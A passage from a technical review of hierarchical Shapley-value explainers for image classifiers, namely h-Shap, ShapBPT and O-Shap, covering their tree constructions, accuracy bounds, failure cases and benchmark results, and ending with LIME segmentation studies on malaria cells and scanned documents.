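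Teneggi and colleagues also derive the average number of games when each pixel is relevant with the same probability, independently of the others. By their formula, about ten relevant pixels scattered over a 1,024×1,024 image take about 81 games, or 1,300 calls. The number rises towards the 349,525 games of the complete tree as more pixels become relevant. h-Shap therefore needs far fewer games when the evidence is small or compact than when it covers most of the image.

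### Why all surviving pixels get the same score

The search computes a Shapley value for every block it visits, but the final map records only which blocks were kept, not their values. Passing the values down the tree would give the wrong answer even when the assumption holds.

Suppose a smear contains six infected cells, five in the top left quadrant and one in the bottom right. Each cell fills one end block, and any one cell is enough for a positive output. These two quadrants score 1/2 each in the first game. If the top left quadrant's score were split equally among its five cells, each would get 1/10, while the cell in the bottom right would keep 1/2.

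| Method | Each of the five cells | The single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the six cells as players | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Owen values with the quadrants as groups | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| h-Shap's final map | 1/6 | 1/6 |

More levels of grouping can make the scores even less equal, as in the earlier example of the dog's ear cut into a tip and a base. The equal weighting at the end removes this effect of the borders.

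It also removes any real differences between the cells, so two infected cells get the same score per pixel even if the network responds more strongly to one of them. The total is 1 whether the network's output was 0.6 or 0.99, so it doesn't show how confident the network was. The example maps in the article do show differences in strength, because Teneggi and colleagues drew them before applying the equal weighting.

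Block borders can still change the share a whole cell gets. If five of the six cells each fit exactly into one end block but the sixth lies across the corner where four blocks meet, nine blocks remain, provided that each fragment is enough for the classifier. The sixth cell's blocks then get 4/9 of the total, and each of the other cells gets 1/9.

### What larger end blocks cost in accuracy

Most searches stop well above single pixels, so the surviving blocks include some irrelevant pixels. Teneggi and colleagues measure the effect by the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the exact Shapley values, which is 1 if the two maps are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. With k relevant pixels, n pixels in total and s pixels per end block, they prove that

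$$\text{similarity}\;\ge\;\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right\}$$

In the proof, if ℓ end blocks survive, they contain ℓs pixels, of which k are relevant, so the similarity is exactly √(k/(ℓs)). Its square is the share of the highlighted area that is relevant. The similarity is lowest when every relevant pixel lies in a different block, so that ℓ = k and the similarity is 1/√s. If there are more relevant pixels than blocks, it is lowest when all blocks survive, which gives √(k/n).

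For s = 100, a block of 10×10 pixels, the bound guarantees a similarity of only 0.1. This is barely better than an uninformative map that gives every pixel the same score. Such a map has a similarity of √(k/n), which is 0.09 for 100 relevant pixels in an image of 100×120.

For compact objects, the similarity is much higher than the guarantee. An object that exactly fills one 10×10 block has a similarity of 1. If it lies across four blocks, 100 of the 400 highlighted pixels are relevant, so the similarity is 0.5. The guarantee is therefore too low to help a user choose s, but the exact formula in the theorem's proof is useful because it shows that similarity depends on how tightly the blocks enclose the object.

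In the theorem, s is the number of pixels in a block, but in the code, Sulam Group's *h-Shap*, it is the length of a block's side. Setting s = 64 in the code therefore gives blocks of 4,096 pixels, for which the theorem guarantees a similarity of only 0.016.

### Three experiments

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks in which a single small object decides the label. One was to find trophozoites, a stage of the malaria parasite, in blood smears, and another used street scenes. For these two tasks, they adapted ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on general photographs.

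| Task | Images | Model and test accuracy | Images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cross among the coloured shapes? | 8,000 artificial images, 100×120 pixels | small convolutional network, over 99% | 300 with one cross, 300 with six |
| Is there a trophozoite in the smear? | 1,328 smears, 1,200×1,600 pixels | ResNet-18, about 94% | 107 |
| Is there a green light in the daytime street scene? | 20,248 frames from San Diego, 960×1,280 pixels | ResNet-18, about 93% | 300 |

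The experiments compared h-Shap, with τ = 0 and with the 70th percentile, against LIME and three explainers from the SHAP library: the partition explainer and two methods that score single pixels using the network's internals. Accuracy was measured as the F1 between the highlighted area and the object, and plotted against runtime. According to the article, h-Shap had the highest F1 and the shortest runtime in all three tasks. It was almost a hundred times faster than the other Shapley-based methods, and its F1 was more than ten times higher. The number of crosses in the artificial images didn't affect its accuracy, whereas the other methods did worse with one cross than with six. h-Shap was faster and more accurate with the 70th percentile than with τ = 0.

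Since F1 cannot exceed 1, a tenfold lead means that the competing methods scored below 0.1. Low scores are easy to get when the object is tiny. A map that highlights the whole 100×120 image covers all of the 10×10 cross but has an F1 below 0.02. With six crosses, the same map scores about 0.1. Some of the competitors' improvement from one cross to six may therefore come from the measure rather than from better explanations.

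The cut-off for highlighting also affects the results. In a separate comparison with the partition explainer, Teneggi and colleagues limited that explainer to 16, 32, 64 and 500 model calls in turn, and counted every pixel with a score above 0.000001 as highlighted. The partition explainer spreads an unsplit block's score over all its pixels, so a block of 750 pixels, a sixteenth of a 100×120 image, counts as highlighted once its total score exceeds 0.00075. h-Shap sets every discarded block to exactly 0, so this cut-off suits it much better. Keeping only each map's highest-scoring pixels would have been fairer to the partition explainer, though it might still have favoured h-Shap.

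h-Shap still has an advantage here, but it appears only after the first level. Two rounds of the partition explainer produce the same four quadrants as one round of h-Shap, using 12 calls instead of 16. Dividing all four quadrants again takes the partition explainer another 160 calls, because each block has many contexts. h-Shap needs 16 calls for each surviving quadrant, so it needs 64 if all four survive and 16 if the evidence is a single cross.

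Two other tests examined how the maps relate to the network. In the first, Teneggi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and recorded the drop in the network's output. On the artificial images, removing pixels by h-Shap's scores mostly erased crosses, while the other methods also erased other shapes. On the smears and street scenes, h-Shap's maps were noisier, and the output did not always fall steadily as pixels were removed. They attribute this to networks that don't fully satisfy the assumption. The second test replaced all the weights of the artificial task's network with random numbers. Every method's maps degraded, as they should, but this shows only that the methods don't ignore the weights.

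All three experiments test h-Shap only on images that the network correctly classified as positive. They show that h-Shap finds the object in those images, but a user can learn little from them about why a network classified a healthy smear as malarial.

### Objects that lie across a border

The assumption fails when the network needs more of an object than one block contains. Suppose an object lies at the centre of the image, with a quarter of it in each quadrant, and the network recognises it if at least half is visible. In the first game, the four quadrants are interchangeable, so each scores 1/4 and survives. The search then enters the top left quadrant with the other three masked. At most a quarter of the object is now visible, so all 16 outputs are 0 and so are all four scores. The same happens in the other three quadrants. After 80 model calls, L is empty, although the network recognises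 the object in the complete image.

If the border cuts the object unevenly, the search loses less of it. Suppose the left part contains 70% of the object and is enough for the network to detect it, while the right part is not. The left part scores 1 and the right part 0, so the search keeps 70% of the object and drops the rest.

### End blocks smaller than the object

The same thing happens lower down the tree if s is too small. If a block is enough for a positive output, the scores of its four parts add up to 1, so at least one scores 1/4 or more and the search continues. Even if the network needs the whole object, the search can stop one level below the smallest block that contains it, because the four pieces score 1/4 each. One level further down, each piece is alone and scores 0.

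This would explain why the map of an infected cell broke down at 5×5 pixels. The workshop version of the article, by Teneggi and colleagues, shows the map getting worse as the sides of the end blocks shrink from 80 to 20 to 5 pixels. To avoid this, they propose lowering s step by step and watching for the point where the map breaks down. This adds no model calls, because a search for small blocks passes through the larger ones anyway.

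### Evidence in two distant places

A network's output may depend on two regions that are far apart. Suppose region A lies in the top left quadrant and region B in the bottom right, and the output is 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. In the first game, the other two quadrants never change the output. A's quadrant adds 1 if B's is already there and nothing otherwise, and the same is true of B's, so each scores 1/2.

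The search keeps both quadrants, then masks everything outside the top left one, including B. The output is 0 for all 16 combinations of its four parts, so every part scores 0 and the search discards them all. The same happens in the bottom right quadrant, because A is now masked. The search ends after 48 calls with an empty map, which is a worse answer than the correct quadrant scores it had after the first 16.

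The partition explainer correctly gives A and B 1/2 each in this case because it also scores the blocks around A while B is visible. These extra contexts take a lot of computation, but they let it detect evidence that works only in combination.

Real networks usually respond a little to partial evidence, and the result then depends on the network's response to each region alone. The table assumes τ = 0 and regions small enough to stay in one block throughout the search.

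| Output with A alone | Output with B alone | Output with both | Scores of A's and B's quadrants in the first game | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | empty |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.45 | A and B |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.3 | A only |

In the second row, A and B each score 0.3 on every later level, so both are kept, but a threshold of 0.35 would have kept both quadrants and then discarded everything inside them. The last row is the most misleading. B triples the output when A is present, yet B is missing from the map and A receives the entire score. A user can tell from an empty map that something has gone wrong, but not from a map with one marked region. A car detector that relies on a car and the road beneath it could produce such a map.

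A simple check is to compare the model's output on the surviving blocks alone with its output on the complete image. In the last row, the model outputs 0.3 on A alone and 0.9 on the complete image, so the map is incomplete. The check takes one more model call.

### Shifted grids and head CT scans

Teneggi and colleagues propose cycle spinning for objects that lie across block borders. The explainer shifts the grid by a small distance, repeats the search, and averages the maps from many shifts. An object split by one grid may fit inside a single block of another. Sulam Group's code offers this as cycle h-Shap. Its example combines four distances between 0 and s with eight directions, for 32 searches.

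The averaged map has softer edges than the blocks, because pixels in the middle of an object lie in a surviving block more often than pixels around it. If an object is centred on the first border, shifts of at most s can move the border off the object only if it is no more than 2s wide. Cycle spinning also doesn't help when the evidence lies in two distant regions, since every shifted search still masks one region while it examines the other.

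Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022) later applied the method to CT scans of the head in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*. They asked whether a network can learn to find bleeding in the brain if radiologists label only whole scans. A scan consists of about 35 images, or slices, and counts as positive if at least one slice shows a bleed, so the labels satisfy the assumption by definition.

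The study first used h-Shap to search the stack of slices for those with a bleed, halving the stack each time. A game with two halves takes four calls, so finding one slice among 32 takes at most 20. This search needs no filler, because the network accepts stacks of any length and the explainer can leave slices out. The study then used h-Shap to find the bleed inside each selected slice, which measures 512×512 pixels. Because bleeds have irregular shapes, it averaged the results over 36 combinations of three distances and twelve directions, and each search stopped at blocks of 64×64 pixels. For a bleed that fits in one block, each search takes three games, so the 36 searches of a slice take about 1,700 calls.

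The study compared these maps with Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer and needs only one pass forward and back through the network. The test images were 1,162 slices from one collection and 130 from another, with bleeds marked by radiologists. Neither explainer was consistently better in F1 across the types of bleed and the two collections, so on slices that the network classified correctly, h-Shap's guarantees did not lead to better localisation than a method that needs much less computation. The original article showed Grad-CAM's maps but left the method out of the F1 comparison on the grounds that it differs too much from Shapley-based methods.

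Teneggi and colleagues also extended the method to more than one label. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect two kinds of infected cell in the same smears, trophozoites and rings, with a separate yes-or-no output for each. The network was about 87% accurate on both, and h-Shap marked the right kind of cell in the two smears that the article shows. Separate outputs don't compete as the classes did in the example with the dog and the cat, so this test doesn't show how h-Shap would do on an ordinary classifier with many competing classes.

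The article's last suggestion is to replace the quadrants with partitions that depend on the image. Rashid and colleagues expect h-Shap to benefit from the colour-based trees of ShapBPT, though they left h-Shap out of their benchmark because it handles only games with yes-or-no outcomes.

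## ShapBPT and O-Shap, trees built from the image

SHAP's partition explainer and h-Shap cut a photograph at its midlines, regardless of where the objects are. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the partition explainer's calculation but uses a tree whose regions follow the colours of the photograph. *Owen-Based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2025) builds its tree from edges in the photograph and the classifier's outputs. Both methods aim to isolate an object in few cuts, because each additional cut doubles the number of contexts in which the explainer has to test a region.

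### How ShapBPT merges pixels

ShapBPT builds its tree from the bottom up, starting with each pixel as its own region. It repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance between them until one region covers the whole image. An image with n pixels takes n − 1 merges, and the last merge becomes the top split of the tree. Philippe Salembier and Luis Garrido described such binary partition trees in 2000 as a way to represent images at several scales.

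The distance between two neighbouring regions is

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\text{clr}^2(T_i,T_j)\cdot\text{area}(T_i,T_j)\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}(T_i,T_j)}$$

All three factors describe the region that the merge would create. To get clr², the program squares the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel and adds the three results. Small, compact regions of similar colour therefore merge first.

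For example, suppose a row of six grey pixels has brightness 30, 33, 80, 81, 85 and 87. The first two belong to a dark object and the other four to a pale background. A strip of m pixels has an area of m and a perimeter of 2m + 2.

| Merge | New region | Brightness range | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pixels 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 × 2 × √6 = 4.9 |
| 2 | pixels 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 × 2 × √6 = 19.6 |
| 3 | pixels 1 and 2 | 3 | 9 × 2 × √6 = 44.1 |
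| 4 | pixels 3 to 6 | 7 | 49 × 4 × √10 = 620 |
| 5 | all six | 57 | 3,249 × 6 × √14 = 72,940 |

The last merge joins the object to the background, so the first cut of the tree separates them with two model calls. Halving the row instead would leave one background pixel with the object, and isolating the object would then take a second round of cuts and six calls.

The area factor keeps a large region from absorbing its neighbours one at a time, which would make the tree lopsided and could make the number of model calls grow exponentially again. But because the distance is a product, area has no effect where the colour is perfectly uniform. For example, two parts of a pure white background have a colour range of 0 and therefore a distance of 0, whatever their sizes.

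The colour range also depends only on the most extreme pixels. A white highlight in a dog's dark eye gives the region around it almost the full range of brightness, so merging that region with any neighbour barely raises the range. In a photograph with strong contrast, most large regions contain both very dark and very light pixels, so area and perimeter largely decide the last merges. Those merges become the first cuts of the tree, which influence the scores most.

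Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 random photographs with a ResNet-50 network and a budget of 100 model calls. Removing the perimeter from the formula lowered the area under the IoU curve (AU-IoU) by 2.65% and max-IoU by 3.78%. Removing colour lowered them by 12.61% and 24.40%. They report no result for the formula without area, because that version produces unbalanced trees.

Colour clearly helps, but a tree that ignores it still reaches about three quarters of the original max-IoU. One reason is that calling the model locates the object whatever the tree looks like. Another is that max-IoU is never close to 0 for a large object, because highlighting the whole photograph overlaps with it. The test measures only localisation, so it doesn't show whether colour also makes the scores more faithful to the model.

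ShapBPT builds the tree before it runs the model, so the merges use none of the budget and the tree is the same for every classifier and class. ShapBPT then splits the regions with the partition explainer's recursion and priority queue.

### Seven benchmarks

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the axis-aligned tree of SHAP's partition explainer and with LIME, each at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model calls. LIME used one region for every five calls. Where the model allowed it, they also tested five methods that use a network's internals, including Grad-CAM. They did not test h-Shap. They scored the methods on insertion, deletion, AU-IoU and max-IoU.

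| Experiment | Images | Model | ShapBPT compared with the axis-aligned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 574 from ImageNet-S50 | ResNet-50 | slightly worse on insertion, better on deletion and both IoU measures |
| E2 | the same 574 | artificial additive model | better at every budget |
| E3 | 621 from ImageNet-S50 | Swin vision transformer | better on all four measures |
| E4 | 274 from MS-COCO | YOLO11s object detector | better on most measures |
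| E5 | 400 faces from CelebA-HQ | network that detects brown hair and glasses | more precise localisation |
| E6 | 280 hazelnuts from MVTec | defect detector | better, most clearly on max-IoU |
| E7 | 593 from ImageNet-S50 | ViT-Base16 vision transformer | better |

The number of faces in E5 is uncertain, because the article also gives it as 106 and 436.

Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT outperformed the other methods, and it beat most of them with only 100 calls. In E1, though, the two kinds of tree were about equally faithful to the network, with one better on insertion and the other on deletion. ShapBPT's advantage there was in overlap with the object, partly because its trees follow colour borders, which often coincide with an object's outline. Grad-CAM reached similar IoU scores in E1 with far less computation, although its maps are blurrier.

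ShapBPT's results are stronger for the two vision transformers, where it also led on insertion and deletion. Rashid and colleagues point out that transformers can often recognise an object when part of it is hidden. Hiding a rectangle that covers a third of a dog may therefore change the output very little, whereas a region that follows the dog's outline can hide the whole animal. This could plausibly explain the larger advantage, but no experiment tests it separately.

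The article reports very small p-values for every experiment and measure. They come from analyses of variance, which test whether all 9 to 14 methods have the same average score. One poor method is enough to produce a tiny p-value, so these tests do not show that ShapBPT beats the axis-aligned tree. The tests also assume that the scores are independent, although every method explains the same photographs.

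### What an additive model can test

IoU cannot show whether a map is right if the network relies on an object's surroundings. E2 avoids this problem with an artificial model whose evidence is known. If G is the marked object, the model's output on a set S of visible pixels is

$$\nu_{\text{lin}}(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

This is the share of the object that is visible. If the object has 1,000 pixels, each adds 0.001 whenever it appears, and background pixels add nothing.

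The model has no interactions, so grouping cannot change the total score of any region. Suppose a region of 100 pixels contains 40 pixels of the object. Its total is 0.04 in every tree and at every budget. If the explainer never splits the region, each pixel gets 0.0004, but the correct scores are 0.001 for the 40 object pixels and 0 for the others. Two trees can differ only in how many such mixed regions remain when the budget runs out. E2 therefore tests how quickly a tree separates the object from its surroundings.

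Finer resolution takes many model calls, and with 1,000 calls the explainer can follow a single path through eight cuts but not nine. In an additive model all contexts give the same answer, so one context per cut would be enough and eight cuts would need only 16 calls. When calls are limited, a tree that reaches the outline in fewer cuts has a large advantage, and ShapBPT beat the axis-aligned tree at all three budgets.

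The convergence test repeats E2 with budgets from 100 to 2,000 calls in steps of 100. The axis-aligned tree needed a much larger budget to reach scores similar to ShapBPT's. Rashid and colleagues conclude that ShapBPT speeds up calculating Shapley coefficients. The test supports this for an additive model, where the nested Owen values of every tree equal the Shapley values. For a network with interactions, a faster search converges to the nested Owen values of ShapBPT's own tree, which can be further from the Shapley values than those of another tree.

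E6 probably has the same limitation. Its defect detector reconstructs a photograph of a hazelnut and marks the places where the reconstruction differs from the original. The value function is the mean squared error on this map of differences. A squared error is a sum over pixels, so if masking blanks out parts of the map, this model is additive as well. In that case, the large gain in max-IoU on the hazelnuts also comes from resolution.

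Splitting an image along colour borders can give misleading scores when its parts interact. Suppose a brown dog with a white chest stands on a pale carpet, and a classifier responds only when the whole dog is visible. The chest may merge with the carpet early on, so that the first cut separates the chest and carpet from the brown coat. In the fully expanded tree, the chest then gets half of the score however small it is, like the tip of the nose in the earlier example.

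With an axis-aligned tree, the same kind of error can appear as a bright strip with a straight edge, which a reader may recognise as an artefact. ShapBPT would produce a bright patch exactly in the shape of the chest, which looks much more like a discovery about the classifier.

### The preference study

E8 is a study with twenty graduate students who had a technical background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of explanation methods. Each student saw photographs of a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench, and ranked four unlabelled maps for each photograph by how much they helped them understand the model's prediction. ShapBPT, LIME and the axis-aligned tree each used 1,000 model calls.

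| Method | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value for the difference from ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| Axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

A Friedman test for any difference in ranking among the four methods gave p = 0.0002. The p-values in the table come from a follow-up Nemenyi test, which compares the methods in pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the difference from the axis-aligned tree is significant. The preference over Grad-CAM and LIME is in the expected direction, but twenty people are too few to confirm it.

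The 80 rankings are not independent, because each student made four of them. Treating them as independent would give a Friedman statistic of about 51, so the reported 19.56 suggests that the test accounted for this. Rashid and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary, but also conclude that people "consistently" find ShapBPT's maps clearer. The students said they chose the maps for their crisp, low-noise look, which is weak evidence that the maps describe the model correctly.

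### How O-Shap builds its tree

Zhou and colleagues presented O-Shap at a data-mining conference in 2025 and posted the paper online in February 2026. The method starts with Canny edge detection, which smooths the photograph, measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and keeps thin lines where the change is strong. O-Shap sets the two thresholds for a line at the 75th and 90th percentiles and thickens the lines slightly to close gaps. Each area enclosed by lines becomes a region at the bottom of the tree.

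O-Shap then runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the photograph set to an average value. The distance between two neighbouring regions Gᵢ and Gⱼ is

$$w(G_i,G_j)=|f(G_i)-f(G_j)|$$

where f is the output on the region alone. The program merges neighbours with similar outputs and repeats this until a single region remains, usually after four or five levels. Zhou and colleagues define the best merge as the one with the smallest total distance. Merging nothing would satisfy this rule, so the method also needs a threshold for when two outputs are similar enough.

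The lenient and strict dog classifiers from earlier show when this works. Suppose the image has four regions, the ear, the muzzle, the tail and the sofa. The lenient classifier outputs 1 for each dog part alone and 0 for the sofa, so the dog parts merge with each other before they merge with the sofa. The strict classifier outputs 1 only when all three dog parts are present, so it outputs 0 for every region alone. All distances are then 0, and the muzzle is as likely to merge with the sofa as with the ear. A real network may have a similar problem, because its outputs for most small fragments shown alone on a plain background could be close together.

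O-Shap's tree also changes with the model. The Owen value is linear only if the groups stay fixed, so O-Shap's scores for the sum of two models need not equal the sum of their separate scores. If two classifiers receive different O-Shap maps for the same photograph, some of the difference may come from the trees. ShapBPT avoids this problem because its tree depends only on the image.

### The T-property

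Zhou and colleagues argue that a good tree should have the positive T-property, a rule from research on class hierarchies. *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation* (2022) defines it for single pixels, requiring that a pixel with a positive label for a class also have a positive label for every class above it. The rule makes sense for classes because every dog, for example, is an animal, so a pixel labelled "dog" must also count as "animal". *Hierarchical Semantic Learning for Multi-Class Aorta Segmentation* (2025) uses the same definition for the parts of the aorta.

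O-Shap applies the rule to regions instead. If the classifier labels a region "dog" when it sees only that region, it must also label every larger region around it "dog". A larger region contains the same dog but also other things, and the classifier may respond to them. Whether a tree has this property therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the region borders.

Zhou and colleagues correctly prove that halved rectangles do not guarantee the property, since a larger rectangle can include background that lowers the output, but the rectangles are not the cause. With the lenient dog classifier, adding pixels never lowers the output, so every tree has the property, including one made of halved rectangles. Another classifier might label the dog alone "dog" but the complete photograph, which also shows a cat, "cat". The complete photograph is at the top of every tree, so any tree that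 contains the dog as a region lacks the property. A poor tree could have the property when a good one does not, if none of the poor tree's regions shows enough of the dog to be labelled "dog".

The proof that O-Shap's tree has the property assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs, which is not generally true of neural networks. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for exactly one dog and 0 otherwise, and a photograph shows two dogs side by side. Each dog alone gets an output of 1, so the distance between them is 0 and O-Shap merges them early. The merged region gets an output of 0, which violates the property.

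The proof also assumes that the tree merges only regions with similar outputs. But the tree has to end in a single region, so the last merges may join a dog to a background with a very different output.

The Owen formula works without the T-property, because its scores add up correctly on any tree. If a larger region gets a lower output than a smaller one inside it, the photograph contains evidence against the class, and an explanation should show it.

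### The claim that only the Owen value will do

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the Owen value is the only rule with four properties. They keep efficiency and linearity but replace symmetry and the null-player property with versions for groups:

- Group symmetry gives two members of a group equal scores if they add the same amount to every set of other members of that group.
- Group dummy gives every member of a group a score of 0 if adding the whole group never changes the output, whichever other groups are visible.

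The Owen value does not have the group dummy property. Suppose a dog and a cat form one group, and the classifier's output for "dog" is 1 when only the dog is visible and 0 otherwise. The dog adds 1 if it enters first and 0 if it enters second, so its Owen value is 1/2. The cat adds 0 if it enters first and −1 if it enters second, so its Owen value is −1/2. The group leaves the output at 0, so the group dummy property requires both scores to be 0. Adding a second group of pixels that never affect the output does not change these scores.

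When all players form one group, equal division is the only rule with all four properties. Every member must score 0 in any model whose output for the complete group is 0. By linearity, the scores in any other model can then depend only on its output for the complete group, and group symmetry makes them equal. A patch of blank wall would get the same score as a dog in the same group, even if the classifier never responded to the wall.

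If every player is its own group, many rules satisfy the properties, because no property compares players from different groups. Suppose the output is 1 when two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. The regions could score 1/2 each, or one could score 1 and the other 0.

Owen's own five axioms do single out the Owen value, and O-Shap's formula could rest on them without any change to the calculation.

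Zhou and colleagues argue for abandoning the original null-player property with an example in which no single pixel of a region has any effect, because its neighbours always make up for it, yet the region as a whole is necessary. This cannot happen if the pixels have no effect in any coalition, because adding them one by one would then never change the output, so adding the whole region wouldn't change it either. A pixel that its neighbours can replace does have an effect when those neighbours are hidden, so the null-player property does not apply to it and its Shapley value need not be 0.

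The weights in O-Shap's formula also need correcting. With K groups, the weight for a set T of groups that enter earlier should be

$$\frac{1}{K\binom{K-1}{|T|}}$$

The paper prints the binomial coefficient as a multiplier instead of a divisor. With two groups this makes no difference, but with three the printed weights add up to 2 instead of 1, and with ten to 4,862. The same error appears in the weights inside each group and in the multi-level version. This is probably a misprint, since scores calculated this way would not generally add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

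### What the O-Shap benchmark measures

Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with six other methods on photographs from ImageNet-S50, using a ResNet-50 network. The table shows the three methods with the highest mean IoU.

| Measure (higher is better) | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.3375 | 0.2780 | 0.2248 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.5692 | 0.5659 | 0.4779 |
| Bounding box | 0.4707 | 0.6149 | 0.4937 |
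| F1 | 0.4172 | 0.4017 | 0.4109 |
| AUC | 0.5867 | 0.5588 | 0.5734 |

O-Shap was clearly ahead only on mean IoU. It came third on the bounding-box measure, behind SHAP and h-Shap. Its F1 was almost the same as h-Shap's, but it took 2.52 seconds per image, while h-Shap took 0.48. The comparison also shows that h-Shap can run on an ordinary classifier with many classes, although its guarantees do not hold for such classifiers.

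These measures appear to test only localisation. Zhou and colleagues also name a faithfulness measure, the area over the perturbation curve, which tracks how the prediction changes as the input is altered, but their results table does not include it. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that O-Shap's scores describe the network better than those of other methods.

The table also omits the axis-aligned tree, the most important comparison for a new way of building trees. That tree appears in a separate ablation, which compares SHAP without segmentation, SHAP with halved rectangles, SHAP with SLIC regions, and O-Shap. The ablation shows heat maps for six kinds of photograph but no average scores. O-Shap's maps look more focused, but a reader cannot tell how often this happens or how much of the improvement comes from the tree. The paper says that the rectangles and SLIC regions lack the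 T-property, but does not count how often they break it.

The measured running times contradict part of the argument for O-Shap. Zhou and colleagues say that SHAP's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, while O-Shap's grows polynomially. Their measurements with ResNet-50 follow.

| Image size | Pixels | SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 1.64 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
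| 96×96 | 9,216 | 1.86 seconds | 0.62 seconds |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 3.65 seconds | 2.52 seconds |
| 256×256 | 65,536 | 4.19 seconds | 3.19 seconds |

The largest images have 64 times as many pixels as the smallest. SHAP takes 2.6 times as long on them, and O-Shap takes 10 times as long. O-Shap is faster at every size, but its advantage shrinks as the images grow. SHAP's small increase suggests that it ran with a fixed budget of model calls, so the times do not show how long exact Shapley values take to compute. A larger network slowed O-Shap less than SHAP. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, O-Shap's time rose from 2.36 to 2.55 seconds, while SHAP's rose from 2.00 to 4.11.

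The polynomial estimate assumes a balanced tree in which each region splits into the same small number of parts. Zhou and colleagues arrange 50 features in a tree that splits into 2, then 5, then 5 parts, and estimate 4,096 model calls. A full set of scores needs 9,724 different coalitions, still far fewer than exact Shapley values require. But O-Shap's merging rule does not limit how many parts a region has, and a region with 30 parts has about a billion coalitions in each context. Going down to single pixels would require far more. An explanation that takes 2.5 seconds must therefore stop at larger regions or use estimates.

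O-Shap's last experiment uses a census table with 14 columns, from which a model predicts income. Zhou and colleagues graphed the correlations between the columns and, for both O-Shap and SHAP, the correlations between the columns' scores. O-Shap's graph matched the column graph more closely than SHAP's did. They take this as a sign of more accurate scores, but a model can rely on one of two correlated columns and ignore the other. The two columns should then get different scores, however closely they are related.

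## Three imaging studies that compared segmentations

The tests of ShapBPT and O-Shap mostly compared complete methods, and O-Shap's comparison of segmentations showed heat maps without scores. A cleaner experiment changes only the regions and keeps the model, images and explainer fixed. But a different segmentation algorithm usually changes both the borders and the number of regions. Several hundred regions are harder to score reliably than twenty, wherever the borders are, so it is easy to attribute an advantage to the borders when it comes from the number of regions.

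Three studies compared segmentations of blood cell images, scanned office documents and CT scans. The studies of cells and documents used LIME, and the CT study used Kernel SHAP.

### Malaria cells

For the 2019 article *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Ludwig Schallner and three co-authors trained a ResNet-50 network to distinguish infected from healthy blood cells. It reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. They then took 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. For each of the 85 cells that the network recognised as infected, they ran LIME, kept only the highest-scoring region, and compared it with the marked area using the Jaccard coefficient, also called IoU.

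| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Quickshift agreed least with the human marking and compact watershed agreed most. But tuning quickshift raised its score by 0.37, about four times the remaining gap to compact watershed. The settings control the size of the regions, which strongly affects the score when the explanation is a single region. If that region contains the whole sign but is twice as large, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5. Schallner and colleagues chose the settings of every algorithm to maximise this coefficient, which requires the human markings, and they mention no separate images for the final test. They also don't report how many regions each algorithm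 produced.

A mean Jaccard coefficient of 0.98 is very high for an automatic region and a hand-drawn mark. For a mark of 300 pixels, it means the two areas differ by only about six pixels. One possible explanation is that the calculation also counted background pixels, which lie outside both areas. At the time, the Jaccard function in the Python library scikit-learn did this for yes-or-no labels. On a 100×100 image, a highlight of 300 pixels that completely missed a 300-pixel mark would then still score 0.94. Counting background pixels favours small regions, and the article describes compact watershed's regions as very small and even. The article defines the coefficient only as the similarity of two sets, which doesn't settle whether background pixels were counted.

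Schallner and colleagues also tried to explain a network that detects stress in tobacco plants. They abandoned this part because only 81 of the 700 photographs showed stressed plants and the network's test accuracy was 50%. Their ranking therefore rests on one task, and it measures only localisation. They warn against generalising it and expect compact watershed to do worse when the relevant features are large and uneven.

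### Scanned pages

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confuses. LIME made copies of each document with some regions blacked out, leaving each region visible in a random half of the copies. They segmented the documents with quickshift, SLIC, text boxes found by character-recognition software, a 4×4 grid, and combinations of text boxes with a grid that divides the rest of the page.

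To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page, with new random copies each time, and correlated the rankings of the regions. A correlation of 1 means every run ranked the regions in the same order. The table also shows local R² and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
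| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
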